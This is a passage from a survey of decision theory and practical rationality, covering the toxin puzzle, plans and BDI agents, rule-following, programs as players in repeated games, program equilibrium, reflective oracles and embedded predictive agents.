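Gauthier believed that the farmer should help. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh separates two claims in his argument: it is rational to acquire the disposition, and, once someone has it, it is rational to act on it. Derek Parfit accepted claims like the first but denied that the second follows. In an example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily and wildly irrational, so that threats no longer affect what he does. Taking the drug was rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Likewise, it may be rational for the farmer to become someone who returns favours, even though returning this one is a mistake. Parfit repeats the argument in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), and notes that Gauthier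 concedes that a moral act may be worse for the person who does it, and that she may know this.

Gauthier's reply begins with what the farmer can choose. Suppose her neighbour's help is worth £1,000 to her and helping him would cost her £400. She gains £600 if she gives a sincere assurance and keeps it, and nothing extra if she harvests alone. She would gain £1,000 if she gave a sincere assurance and then changed her mind, but she cannot choose this course in advance, because an assurance she planned to break would not be sincere. The best course she can choose therefore includes helping, and Gauthier thinks this gives her a sufficient reason to help when the time comes.

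He also rejects the excuse that the farmer who harvests alone has done as well as a rational person can. Her strength or her talent for lying may limit what she can do, but rationality is only a way of choosing among the acts open to her. If people who successfully follow their reasons predictably end up worse off by their own standards, he suspects a mistake in the account of reasons.

According to Darwall (2022), Gauthier moves from the claim that it is rational to accept a theory of rationality to the claim that the theory is correct. This inference is invalid for most theories, since a billionaire could make it rational for someone to believe that the earth is flat without making the belief true. Gauthier needs the further premise that rationality, unlike the shape of the earth, gets its content from the agent's aim. But his imagined objector accepts this premise too, and applies the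 aim to each act at the moment of choice, whereas Gauthier applies it to ways of deliberating. The aim "that my life go as well as possible" does not settle which of them is right. Darwall compares the disagreement with one in ethics. A person who judges everything by its results may admire a devoted father's character, because devoted fathers do more good overall, and still think he acts wrongly when he favours his own child. Critics later raised the same objection against FDT.

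Gauthier did not think that one should carry out every plan that was worth adopting. According to MacIntosh's (2022) list of his principles, a rational person does not carry out an intention when she expects to end up worse off by doing so than if she had never formed it. This does not rule out drinking the toxin, since without the intention to drink it the woman would not have received the million. Now suppose a shopkeeper threatens a price war to keep a rival from opening. He earns 100 if the rival stays away, 50 if they share the market, and −20 in a price war, and without a threat the rival is sure to open. If the threat works nine times out of ten, the plan to threaten and, if necessary, fight has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−20) = 88, compared with 50 for making no threat. But if the rival opens anyway, fighting leaves the shopkeeper worse off than if he had never made the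 threat, so Gauthier tells him not to fight, and therefore not to form the intention.

A shopkeeper who follows this advice, and whose rival can tell a sincere threat from a bluff, earns 50 when he could have expected 88. So Gauthier's own agents sometimes do worse than they might. He admits in general terms that no link between reasons and aims can always prevent this, because people deliberate at different times. This weakens his case against the straightforward maximiser, which rested on her doing worse than she might. He can still argue that this happens to his agents less often.

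Others deny that drinking the toxin is rational just because intending to drink it was. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy rejects both Gauthier's argument from self-interest and the argument that an intention is a promise to oneself.

Edward McClennen, in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, connects Gauthier's thesis with his own idea of resolute choice. A *resolute* agent adopts the best overall plan and follows it later, even where she would have chosen differently without a plan. McClennen contrasts her with a *sophisticated* agent, who predicts what she will want later and adopts only plans that she will then want to carry out. If a lawyer charges £100 to draw up a binding contract, the sophisticated farmer pays and ends up with £500, while the resolute farmer keeps her word without a contract and ends up with £600. The minimaxer who keeps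 to her rule after the signal arrives is also resolute.

McClennen's comparison shows that resolution costs less than precommitment, and that people can be resolute without taking a drug or deceiving themselves. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both McClennen's and Gauthier's accounts of how the rationality of an intention bears on the act. A follower of Parfit can also reply that the £600 comes from the whole plan. By the time the farmer has to help, her crops are in, and she can no longer gain any of the £1,000 by helping.

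### Plans for agents with limited time

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) defends keeping to plans on the grounds that people have little time to deliberate and need to coordinate what they do now with what they and others will do later. This defense does not depend on rewards for intending. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to go to Rome on Friday, but has not yet decided how to get there. Her partial plan gives her something to work out next, such as which train to catch, and rules out lunch in London on Friday. It also lets a friend in Rome count on seeing her. For a plan to do all this, it must fit her beliefs and her other plans, and she must work out the means in time. Above all, she must not keep reopening the question of whether to go. Bratman therefore treats an intention as a separate state from the beliefs and desires that Lewis used to define a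 rational agent.

How firmly an agent should hold to an intention depends on how much time and effort reconsidering it takes. Suppose a courier needs five minutes to rethink her route, and a closed road delays her by 30 minutes if she has not planned around it. If a road ahead is closed at one stop in twenty, rethinking at every stop takes five minutes each time and saves an average of 1.5. If a road is closed at one stop in four, rethinking saves an average of 7.5 minutes and is worth the time. She could do better still by rethinking only when she hears a traffic warning. Each of these habits is a procedure in Russell and Subramanian's sense, and one compares them by their average results over many journeys.

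In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the theory into a design for a computer agent. A filter removes options that conflict with the agent's plans before it spends any time comparing them. An override lets a conflicting option through if it looks important enough. During the 1990s Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed a logic and a family of programs along similar lines, known as *belief-desire-intention* or BDI systems. A typical BDI program repeats this cycle:

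1. Update its beliefs from its sensors.
2. List the goals it could now pursue, and drop those that conflict with its intentions.
3. Commit itself to one or more of the remaining goals.
4. Take a suitable plan from a stored library and carry out the next step.
5. Give up any intention that it has achieved or now believes impossible, and decide whether to reconsider the others.

In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff tested different settings of the cycle's last step in a simulated world where targets appeared and vanished. "Bold" agents, which finished each plan before thinking again, did well when the world changed slowly, but "cautious" agents, which reconsidered after every step or so, did better when it changed fast. The cycle shows that programmers can give an agent stable intentions, and that these help when its thinking takes time. But no step in the cycle maximises expected utility, so a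 BDI system fits that rule only if its designer has chosen the goals, plans and settings well.

Bratman also wants agents to stick to their plans, but he disagrees with Gauthier and McClennen about the toxin. The woman with the toxin needs only a moment to reconsider and see that drinking will bring only illness, so the time deliberation takes gives her no reason to avoid it. "Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention" (1998) adds a test based on regret. A pianist who loves wine plans not to drink at dinner, because wine spoils her playing later in the evening. At dinner she would rather have the wine, but she would later regret giving in and would be glad if she had held out, so she has a reason to keep to her plan. The woman with the toxin would not regret leaving it in the bottle. Bratman concludes that drinking it would be irrational, and that a rational agent who knows this cannot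 simply form the intention to drink. On his view, planning is a useful procedure for agents with limited time, but it does not turn past benefits into reasons to act.

### Principles that make someone an agent

For Bratman, a person without plans would be an inefficient agent, but Christine Korsgaard argues that a person without principles would not be an agent at all. In *Self-Constitution* (2009) she describes Jeremy, a student who sits down to study for an exam but feels restless and goes for a walk. He sees an interesting book in a shop window and goes in, but before he finds the book he meets a friend who invites him for a beer. The bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without drinking and is in too much pain to study. Each step follows from a desire he had at the time, yet he gets nothing done.

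Korsgaard thinks that if a person were always like this, there would be no difference between *her* doing something and a desire moving her body. To act, she has to endorse one of her desires, and for this she needs a principle that would also apply on other occasions. Korsgaard compares the principle to a city's constitution. The citizens want different things, and the *city* can decide something only because they have a procedure for settling disputes. Korsgaard doubts that "maximise expected utility" could be such a principle on its own. It takes the agent's desires as given, so it gives Jeremy no reason to keep studying for his exam when he starts to want a beer.

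David Velleman also looks for what makes a movement somebody's act. On the usual account, a desire and a belief cause an intention, which causes a movement of the body. In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), he complains that in this account nobody *does* anything. He adds a further motive, which strengthens the motivation for whatever the person has most reason to do. In much of his work he describes this motive as a desire to understand oneself. In one example, a man walking up Fifth Avenue suddenly realises that he has no idea why he is there, and he stops until he remembers. On Velleman's view, people do what they expect to do and can make sense of, so forming an intention resembles telling a story and then making it true.

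A program could do at least part of this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that writes a running story about a character called Gilbert, whose adventures resemble the robot's. In "The Self as Narrator", Velleman argued that if the story also guides the robot, so that it tends to go where it has written that Gilbert will go next, then the narrator is in control and Gilbert is not merely fictional. On this view, a loop between self-description and behaviour makes someone an agent, and an engineer could specify such a loop.

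Korsgaard's principles are harder to treat in this way. She requires that the agent be able to step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, and that she be able to violate the principle she accepts. A calculator does not decide to violate the rules of arithmetic, but a program can have a principle without always obeying it. Suppose one part of a program stores the principle "finish what you start" and checks each possible act against it, while other parts generate signals for going for a walk or having a beer, and the program acts on the strongest signal. It will sometimes act against its principle, record the failure and adjust the strengths. It can even replace the principle with another. It does so by a fixed process, but Korsgaard believes that people do not choose their most basic principle either, because nobody could choose anything without it. Her remaining objection would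 be that the program does not regard the principle as *its own*, in the way that Putnam's man torn between two lives wants to decide for himself who to be. A defender of the program needs to explain what this involves beyond storing a principle, applying it and being able to revise it.

David Enoch raised a different difficulty in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). Even if only creatures that follow certain principles count as agents, someone can ask why she should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", which is very similar to an agent but doesn't follow those principles. If Enoch is right, we could discover the algorithm that all agents run without knowing whether anyone has a reason to run it.

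### How a rule leads to a conclusion

Any theory that describes agents by rules has to explain how a rule gets applied. Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) shows how the explanation can go wrong. The Tortoise accepts two premises:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same.

Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept the conclusion Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise asks why it should. Achilles answers that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, has him write this down as a further premise, C, and asks why it should accept Z now. Achilles has to add that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on without end.

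An agent who treated her decision rule as one more belief would have the same problem. She might accept "do the act with the highest expected utility" and "breaking the egg has the highest expected utility" and still not break the egg. Adding "if both of these are true, break the egg" to her beliefs would not help.

A computer can follow a rule that isn't stored as a sentence in its memory. Suppose a program stores "if it is raining, take the umbrella" and "it is raining". Its interpreter matches "it is raining" with the first half of the conditional, writes "take the umbrella", and sends a signal to a mechanical arm. The interpreter does this because of how it works, without consulting a further sentence. A programmer could move the interpreter's rule into memory, but some other mechanism would then have to apply it. This is a good answer to the regress, but it raises a problem for the logical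 version of the descriptive reading. An agent cannot consist only of a consistent set of sentences, because something has to take her from one sentence to the next, and from the last one to an act.

The answer may also seem too easy, since a domino falls without consulting a premise, yet it does not infer anything. In "What Is Inference?" (2014), Paul Boghossian describes a depressive whose thought "I am having so much fun" always causes him to think "but there is so much suffering in the world". He has not inferred the second thought from the first. Boghossian requires that a person who infers *take* her premises to support her conclusion, and draw the conclusion because of this. Yet if taking is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, she needs another inference to use that belief, and the Tortoise's regress starts again. Boghossian therefore explains inference as following a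 rule. He finds no satisfactory account of rule-following in terms of intentions or dispositions, and suggests that it may be basic, so that one cannot explain it in other terms.

John Broome agrees that reasoning is following a rule but thinks rule-following can be explained. In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), he holds that a person who follows a rule is disposed to behave in a certain way and to have this seem right to her. This seeming is open to correction, so if she checked her steps and found a slip, the conclusion would no longer seem right. She needs no prior belief that her premises support her conclusion, so the regress does not start. Boghossian worries that people are also disposed to make mistakes. A child who often forgets to carry the one is disposed to give wrong sums, but the rule she is following may still be addition.

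On Broome's account, a program has a fair chance of counting as reasoning. One component could generate conclusions while another checks each step against the stored rules and withdraws any conclusion that fails. This program would withdraw the depressive's second thought if he offered it as a conclusion from the first. Whether a step "seems right" to the program depends on whether seeming right is more than a state that passes this check and would change if the check failed. Boghossian can ask what makes the checker follow one rule rather than a slightly different one that has given the same results so far, but he could ask the same about a person's brain. If rule-following is basic in people, his argument gives no test for whether a machine does it too.

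### Judgement that no code captures

John McDowell objects in "Virtue and Reason" (1979), following Aristotle, that no set of rules can capture what a practically wise person knows. A kind person will meet cases in which it would be wrong to apply the rule "tell your friends the truth", and if she adds an exception, she will meet others in which the exception is wrong. McDowell sees no reason to expect this process to end in a complete code. On his view, a wise person notices which feature of the situation matters, and people who share her outlook can understand her reasons.

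McDowell argues that kindness can be as rational as arithmetic even though no code lies behind it. Many philosophers assume that conduct without a code cannot be consistent, and hence cannot be rational, which McDowell calls a prejudice. He uses an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6 and so on reaches 1,000, writes 1,004, 1,008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Nothing the pupil said or did earlier excludes this. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, people's confidence that they are following the same rule rests on the responses they share, and not on a mechanism in the mind that guarantees each step.

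The best computational reply is that an algorithm need not be a code in McDowell's sense. A program can learn to recognise handwritten digits by adjusting millions of numbers until its answers match a large set of labelled examples. Nobody can turn those numbers into a short definition of a seven, and any definition would have exceptions, but the program is still an algorithm. A wise person might also carry out a computation that neither she nor anyone else could state as a list of principles. A decision theorist can also leave most of the wise person's wisdom out of the rule, because the expected utility formula prescribes only how to combine probabilities with utilities, and her sense of what matters can go into the utilities.

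McDowell could accept that such a program exists. But he would argue that somebody without the wise person's outlook could not tell whether it was handling a new case correctly, any more than a person who cannot read could check a program that reads digits, so the engineers would have to ask her. And if a decision theorist derives the utilities from her considered verdicts, the formula will agree with her about those cases whatever her verdicts are. McDowell's argument therefore only slightly weakens the idea that a wise person runs an algorithm, but it is a strong objection to using a decision rule as the standard for her acts, because in hard cases one would have to test the rule against her judgement.

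## Players as programs in game theory, from 1985

Economists began to replace players with programs some years before Danielson did, for reasons other than morality. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by switching alone. Many games have several equilibria, and theorists kept proposing stricter definitions to pick out the reasonable ones. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) wrote that it was easy to name at least ten rival definitions, each with a serious claim to be the right one. He came to think that game theory needs an account of how players reason, and in the second part of the paper (Binmore 1988) he explored what it would take to model them as computing machines.

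Repeated games gave another reason to model players as programs. In a single prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But if two players meet repeatedly with no known last round, each can threaten to punish the other for defecting. Under a group of results known as the Folk Theorem, such threats can sustain almost any average payoffs in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least as much as she could secure if the other tried to minimise her payoff. The theory therefore predicts very little. However, a player needs memory to carry out a threat, so a theory that limits memory, or lowers a player's payoff for using it, might rule out some of these equilibria.

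### Small machines in long games

Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, has each player choose a finite automaton to play the repeated game for her. Its input is the other player's last move and its output is its own next move. In each round both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, she gets 4 and the other gets nothing. An automaton known as "grim" has two states and starts in the friendly one:

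| State | Move | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | cooperate | stay friendly | become hostile |
| Hostile | defect | stay hostile | stay hostile |

Two copies of grim cooperate forever. A player who defects against grim gets 4 once and at most 1 in every later round, so if she cares enough about the future, she cannot do better than cooperate.

In 1986 Rubinstein assumed that a player wants the highest payoff and, among machines that earn the same payoff, prefers the one with the fewest states. Two copies of grim are then no longer in equilibrium. Neither machine ever enters its hostile state, so a player can delete that state and earn the same payoff with a machine that always cooperates. But the other player can then defect against her for ever at no risk.

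Cooperation can survive even when players prefer machines with fewer states, provided the machines use their punishment state in normal play. For example, a two-state machine can start by defecting, switch to cooperating once the other player has also defected, and return to the start if the other player defects again. Two copies of this machine both defect in the first round and cooperate from then on. A player who replaced one copy with a one-state machine would do worse. Always defecting would earn 1 and 4 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5 instead of 3. Always cooperating would earn nothing, because the other machine would never leave its starting state.

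Rubinstein and Dilip Abreu showed that in any equilibrium of this kind the two machines have equally many states, and that whenever one player makes the same move in two rounds, the other player's move is also the same in both. Rubinstein explains this with two paratroopers, one who must jump after counting to 100 and another who must jump after counting to 101. Counting is a strain, so the second man stops counting and jumps when he sees the first man jump. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two players' moves therefore either match in every round or differ in every round.

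In 1985, Abraham Neyman studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. He limited the number of states a player's machine could have, but using more states within that limit did not lower the player's payoff. Without a limit on states, players defect in every round, because they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the first.

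A simpler game from Rubinstein's book shows how limiting a program's complexity differs from penalizing it. The game lasts up to 100 rounds, and in each round both players choose whether to continue or stop. If both continue, each gets 3 and the game goes on. If only one stops, that player gets 5, the other gets nothing, and the game ends. If both stop, each gets 1 and the game ends. Each player wants to stop just before the other does, so in the only equilibrium both stop in the first round and get 1, although each could have had 300 if both had continued through every round.

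Against an opponent who always continues, the only profitable change is to stop in round 100, which gains 2. A machine needs 100 states to count that far, while a machine that always continues needs one. If the rules limit the number of states, continuing to the end is an equilibrium only when the limit is below 100, because then no machine can count to the last round. If the rules instead deduct from a player's payoff for each state, continuing is an equilibrium when the deduction for the 99 extra states is at least 2 in total, or about 0.02 each. A player could still use the counting machine but would gain nothing by it.

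Neyman's result holds even when the machines have far more states than the game has rounds. In his equilibrium, the players begin by briefly using their moves as coded messages. Each has to remember and confirm the other's message, which takes up the states she would need to count the rounds. Rubinstein finds this use of moves as a language artificial. He also doubts that any of these models explains why people cooperate. He thinks that even people with all the time and talent they needed wouldn't stop in the first round, because reasoning backwards from the last round is a mathematician's technique that most people don't use.

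### Paying for computation

A program may answer one question in a second and need a century for another, so the number of states is a crude measure of effort. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) let players choose Turing machines and reduce each player's payoff according to what her machine does on the input it receives. In their first example, a player sees a random odd number. She can say whether it is prime, winning $2 if she is right and losing $1,000 if she is wrong, or decline to answer and take $1. Under traditional theory, which ignores the effort of calculation, she should work out the answer however long the number is, but most people would take the dollar once the number got long enough.

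In a more exact version, the number lies between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹, so it has 31 digits, and testing whether it is prime reduces the payoff by 2. A program that tests the number and answers correctly therefore gets 2 − 2 = 0. About 3% of odd numbers of this size are prime, so a program that always prints "composite" loses about 27 on average. The best program declines to answer and gets 1.

Yet for each particular number there is a better program. If the number is prime, a program that prints "prime" without reading it earns 2. Wald's Bayesian could find the best complete rule by finding the best act for each signal separately. Here one has to judge the program as a whole, because a program that gave the best answer to every number would have to test them all, and the tests would reduce the player's payoff.

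Penalising players for computation can also leave a game without any equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the winner gains 1 point and the loser loses 1. Without penalties, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds. Now suppose that a program that always makes the same move is penalised 1 point and a program that randomises is penalised 2. Whatever the opponent does, some single move does at least as well on average, before penalties, as any random mixture, and its penalty is smaller. So neither player would randomise. But if both make fixed moves, at least one of them is not winning and could win by switching.

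Halpern and Pass show that the difficulty remains even if the first 10,000 steps do not reduce a player's payoff. A program that tosses a fair coin at most T times can produce only probabilities of the form m/2^T, none of which equals one third. But it can come very close, and two programs that do so are nearly in equilibrium, because neither player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching. Halpern and Pass also prove that equilibria exist under certain conditions, including that randomising does not reduce a player's payoff.

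Halpern and Pass give a simpler account of cooperation than Neyman's. The strategy "tit for tat" cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A machine that receives that move as its input needs no memory to play this strategy. The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which requires counting the rounds. With the payoffs that Halpern and Pass use, the defection gains 2. If the game lasts 50 rounds and each round counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, that gain is worth about 0.01 at the start. If using memory reduces a player's payoff by slightly more than this, tit for tat is an equilibrium.

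Halpern and Pass concede that one can make any computable strategy look optimal by setting a high enough cost for the alternatives. One therefore has to measure the costs independently, as in resource-rational analysis.

In *Discussion of "Foundations of Game Theory"*, the economist Eddie Dekel questioned whether modeling players as automata shows anything about how people think. He pointed out that one can use automata without supposing that people resemble them, by assuming only that players prefer simple strategies, an assumption economists had often made already. He welcomed automata as one of several sources of assumptions, since every theory of decisions rests on intuition somewhere, but he thought Binmore's focus on machines was too narrow.

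### Best replies that no program computes

Rubinstein limits the machine that plays the game but not the person who selects it, so the automaton describes only part of the agent. The person has a harder problem than before, because she must weigh the machine's payoff against its size. Rubinstein does not find this odd, since people often calculate at length before giving simple instructions to others or to their later selves.

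Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, asked whether one kind of machine could both play a repeated game and select the strategies for it. Every strategy that a finite automaton can carry out has a best reply that some finite automaton can carry out. There may be no finite automaton that can find this reply, but a Turing machine always can. Nachbar and Zame proved that in many repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some strategies that a Turing machine can carry out have no best reply that any Turing machine can carry out.

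A simpler game shows how this can happen. Number all the programs. In round n, an opponent asks the player to say "yes" or "no". Both answers pay the same at the time, but the opponent will fine her later if her answer matches what program n prints when given the number n. The opponent can do this mechanically by running more of the programs for longer after each round. A perfect reply exists, which is to give the opposite of any answer program n prints. But no program can produce that reply in every round. If a program produces the player's answers, it is somewhere on the list, say at number 5,000, so in round 5,000 her answer matches what program 5,000 prints and she is fined.

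### Two machines that predict each other

Binmore raised a more basic difficulty for players that are Turing machines, each given a full description of the other before play. A perfectly rational machine should be able to predict its opponent from that description. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes Binmore's conclusion that a machine can do this, but that it cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

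They illustrate the difficulty with matching pennies, a game in which each player shows heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins match, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose that both programs always predict correctly and make the winning move.

1. Say that the matcher's program plays heads.
2. The mismatcher's program predicts heads and plays tails.
3. The matcher's program predicts tails and plays tails.
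4. But it was supposed to play heads.

Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction, so the two programs cannot both be perfect. If each tries to predict the other by running it, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, and neither ever makes a move, even with unlimited time and memory.

A stronger version of the argument needs only one would-be perfect player. For any program P that plays the matcher's part, somebody can write a mismatcher that runs P on the mismatcher's own code, waits for P's move and plays the opposite. P then either makes a move and loses, or calculates forever. Putnam used the same construction against Carnap's robot, with a sequence of symbols in place of an opponent. In 1990 the economist Luca Anderlini developed Binmore's argument into a theorem that no Turing machine always plays correctly against every opponent.

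Rubinstein shows that the result depends on the game and on what happens when a machine never produces a move. He gives each player a default act for that case. Suppose two people want to spend the evening together, she prefers option a and he prefers option b, and both default to b. Each player's best reply is to match the other, so a program can run its opponent's program and copy its move. If the opponent's program never finishes, neither does the copying program, and both players default to b, so they still match. A program that always plays the best reply, like this one, exists whenever the two default acts form a Nash equilibrium.

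It doesn't exist in the following game, where both players again default to b. The first payoff in each pair is the row player's.

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays a | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays b | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays c | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

The game has an obvious equilibrium in which both play a. But b is never the row player's best reply, so a row program that is always right has to reach a decision against every opponent. A hostile column program can therefore run the row program and wait for its answer. If the answer is a, the column program plays b, and if the answer is c, it plays a, so the row program is wrong in both cases.

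The column program in this example does badly, and most opponents don't want to confuse the other player if doing so hurts them. Rubinstein doubts that the theorem matters much for economics, where ordinary limits on time, memory and observation cause more interesting problems. The theorem does matter for the idea that a rational agent is a program, because the decision rule "make the best reply to whatever the other player does" defines a function that, in some games, no program can compute for every opponent.

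### Programs that compare code

A program can respond to its opponent's code without predicting what the opponent will do. Rubinstein compares two rules for a prisoner's dilemma played once. If both players follow the rule "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates", they might both cooperate or both defect. The rule "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me" removes this ambiguity. It can be written as a program that cooperates if the other program's code is the same as its own and otherwise defects.

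A program can check whether an opponent's program is identical to it without containing a complete copy of itself, which would make it longer than itself. Rubinstein, following a 1988 paper by Howard, shows how. The program's first line stores a text consisting of all the remaining lines. The program then tests whether the remaining lines of the opponent's code match the stored text, and whether the opponent's first line is an instruction to store that same text. If both tests succeed, the two programs are identical.

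Suppose two people each submit this program in a game with the payoffs used earlier (3, 1, 4 and 0). Both programs cooperate, and each person gets 3. If one person submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the person who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by changing her program, although the game is played only once and defecting is the better act whatever the other does. Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of solution *program equilibrium* in 2004. The same method works in other games, where any outcome can arise in a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as she could get while the other was punishing her.

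A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. The other program reads the code a person submits, so her choice of code causes its move, and by CDT's formula she should submit the program that cooperates with its copies. But neither of Lewis's twins reads anything that the other's choice could alter, so by the same formula each should still defect. Program equilibrium is therefore a theory about which program to submit, and it leaves open what an agent should do if she discovers that she is already one of the programs.

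It is also fragile. If one of the two people adds a blank line or renames a variable, her program behaves exactly as before, but the two texts no longer match and both programs defect. Two programmers who had the same idea independently would almost certainly write it differently. They could agree on a standard text in advance, but then much of the work of cooperating would be done before the game began. Nor can a program simply test whether its opponent behaves as it does, because no program can decide this for every possible pair. (Later programs look for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, which makes them less sensitive to wording.)

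### Oracles that answer some questions at random

Fallenstein and colleagues deal with Binmore's difficulty by giving every machine access to an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. Their *reflective* oracle answers questions about machines that use the same oracle. An oracle that can determine whether any ordinary program halts would not be enough, since it could not in general predict a machine that also uses the oracle. Each question to the reflective oracle has the form "Does machine M output 1 with probability greater than p?" The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

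A machine can query an oracle about whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any constant answer would be wrong, because the machine would always output 0 if the answer were always yes, and always output 1 if it were always no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is then allowed to answer randomly.

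An agent can use the oracle to choose between two acts. Let u₁ and u₀ be the expected utilities of acts 1 and 0, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2

This is above 1/2 exactly when act 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle about this machine with p set to 1/2, and takes act 1 if the answer is yes.

Suppose a win in matching pennies is worth 1 and a loss 0, and the mismatcher plays heads with probability 0.7. Heads is then worth 0.7 to the matcher and tails 0.3, so the formula gives 0.7, the oracle answers yes, and the matcher plays heads for certain. But the oracle would then make the mismatcher play tails for certain, which contradicts the assumed probability of 0.7. The only consistent possibility is that both play heads with probability 1/2. Each is then indifferent, and the oracle may answer their questions at random.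 Game theorists usually get the same result by allowing players to randomise, but here the randomness comes from the oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of such agents. If the oracle answers their questions correctly, their actions form a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it. The agents don't need to be told who the players are, since each treats the others as ordinary parts of the world, like rocks or clouds. But in a game with several equilibria, such as the couple's choice of how to spend the evening, the oracle determines which one they play. The result therefore shows that agents can consistently predict one another, but it doesn't show which equilibrium a player should expect, the problem that led Binmore to model players as machines.

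These agents also follow CDT. To evaluate an act, an agent replaces its own output with that act and leaves the other programs unchanged. Two identical agents in a prisoner's dilemma would therefore both defect.

### An agent that predicts its own acts

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate, gives simpler ones a higher prior probability, updates on what it observes and plans to get the most reward. It has no beliefs about its own future actions. The agents in the 2025 paper have hypotheses about whole *universes*, which include the agent as well as its surroundings. Such an agent predicts its own actions the same way it predicts everything else, and updates on each action it takes.

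Let w(λ) be the agent's probability for universe λ, and λ(a) the probability that the agent does act a in that universe. After doing a, its probability for λ becomes

w(λ | a) = w(λ) × λ(a) / Σ w(μ) × μ(a)

where the sum runs over all the universes μ. The *embedded best response* is the plan with the highest expected reward when the agent predicts the results of each act with these updated probabilities. This is EDT's formula, applied to an agent that acts many times. If each universe fixes everything that happens, an act rules out all the universes in which the agent does something else, and the agent picks the act that leaves the best ones.

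In the prisoner's dilemma that Meulemans and colleagues use, mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a player who defects alone gets 3 while the other gets nothing. Suppose an agent gives these probabilities to four kinds of universe:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| The agent defects | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the agent cooperates, the probability that the other player does too is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, so cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so the agent cooperates. If all four probabilities were 0.25, cooperating would be worth 1 and defecting 2, so the agent would defect. With these payoffs, the agent cooperates only if the probability that the two act alike exceeds 3/4.

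Predicting its own acts is therefore not enough to make an agent cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent behaves just like an ordinary one if its prior probabilities treat its policy and its surroundings as independent. They argue that a preference for simple hypotheses rules out such independence. Two copies of a 1,000-bit program take little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while two unrelated programs of that length take about 2,000. Each extra bit halves a universe's prior probability, so the agent's policy always gives it some information about its surroundings. But there are far more ways for two programs to differ than to match, and this information may fall well short of the 3/4 needed here.

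As always with EDT's formula, the agent has to give every act a nonzero probability. Its hypotheses must also include the universe it lives in, which is difficult because that universe contains the agent. Suppose two agents are learning about each other and one adds the other's policy to its list of hypotheses. Its own best policy may then change, so the other has to revise its list, and so on. Reflective oracles solve this problem by allowing a class of hypotheses that contains the agents that use it. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative, a predictor that can reason about universes whose agents use the same predictor.

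When the condition holds, the agent's predictions about the world and itself become accurate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that several such agents will approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including those about how similar the others are to it. This can support cooperation in a single game between copies, which a Nash equilibrium cannot. However, an agent can accurately predict what it will do and still be wrong about what would happen if it did something else. If two agents defect in every round, each will correctly predict more defection, but neither will get any evidence about how the other would have acted in a round where it cooperated itself.

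Meulemans and colleagues use an evidential formula rather than a causal one. With a causal formula, the agent would update on what it observes but not on its own acts, and it would defect against its copy. They prefer the evidential formula because it makes new kinds of cooperation possible and because it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. Neither reason rebuts Lewis's argument for defecting. Meulemans and colleagues leave functional decision theory aside because they find it hard to formalise for an agent that acts repeatedly.

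## Choosing the output of one's own algorithm, from 2006

An agent that treats its own act as evidence may cooperate with a copy of itself, but it would respond the same way to any other equally strong correlation. Theories that began to appear in 2006 give a more specific reason to cooperate. Two copies of a program return the same output because they carry out the same computation, and in these theories the agent chooses what that computation returns.

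### Drescher's transparent boxes

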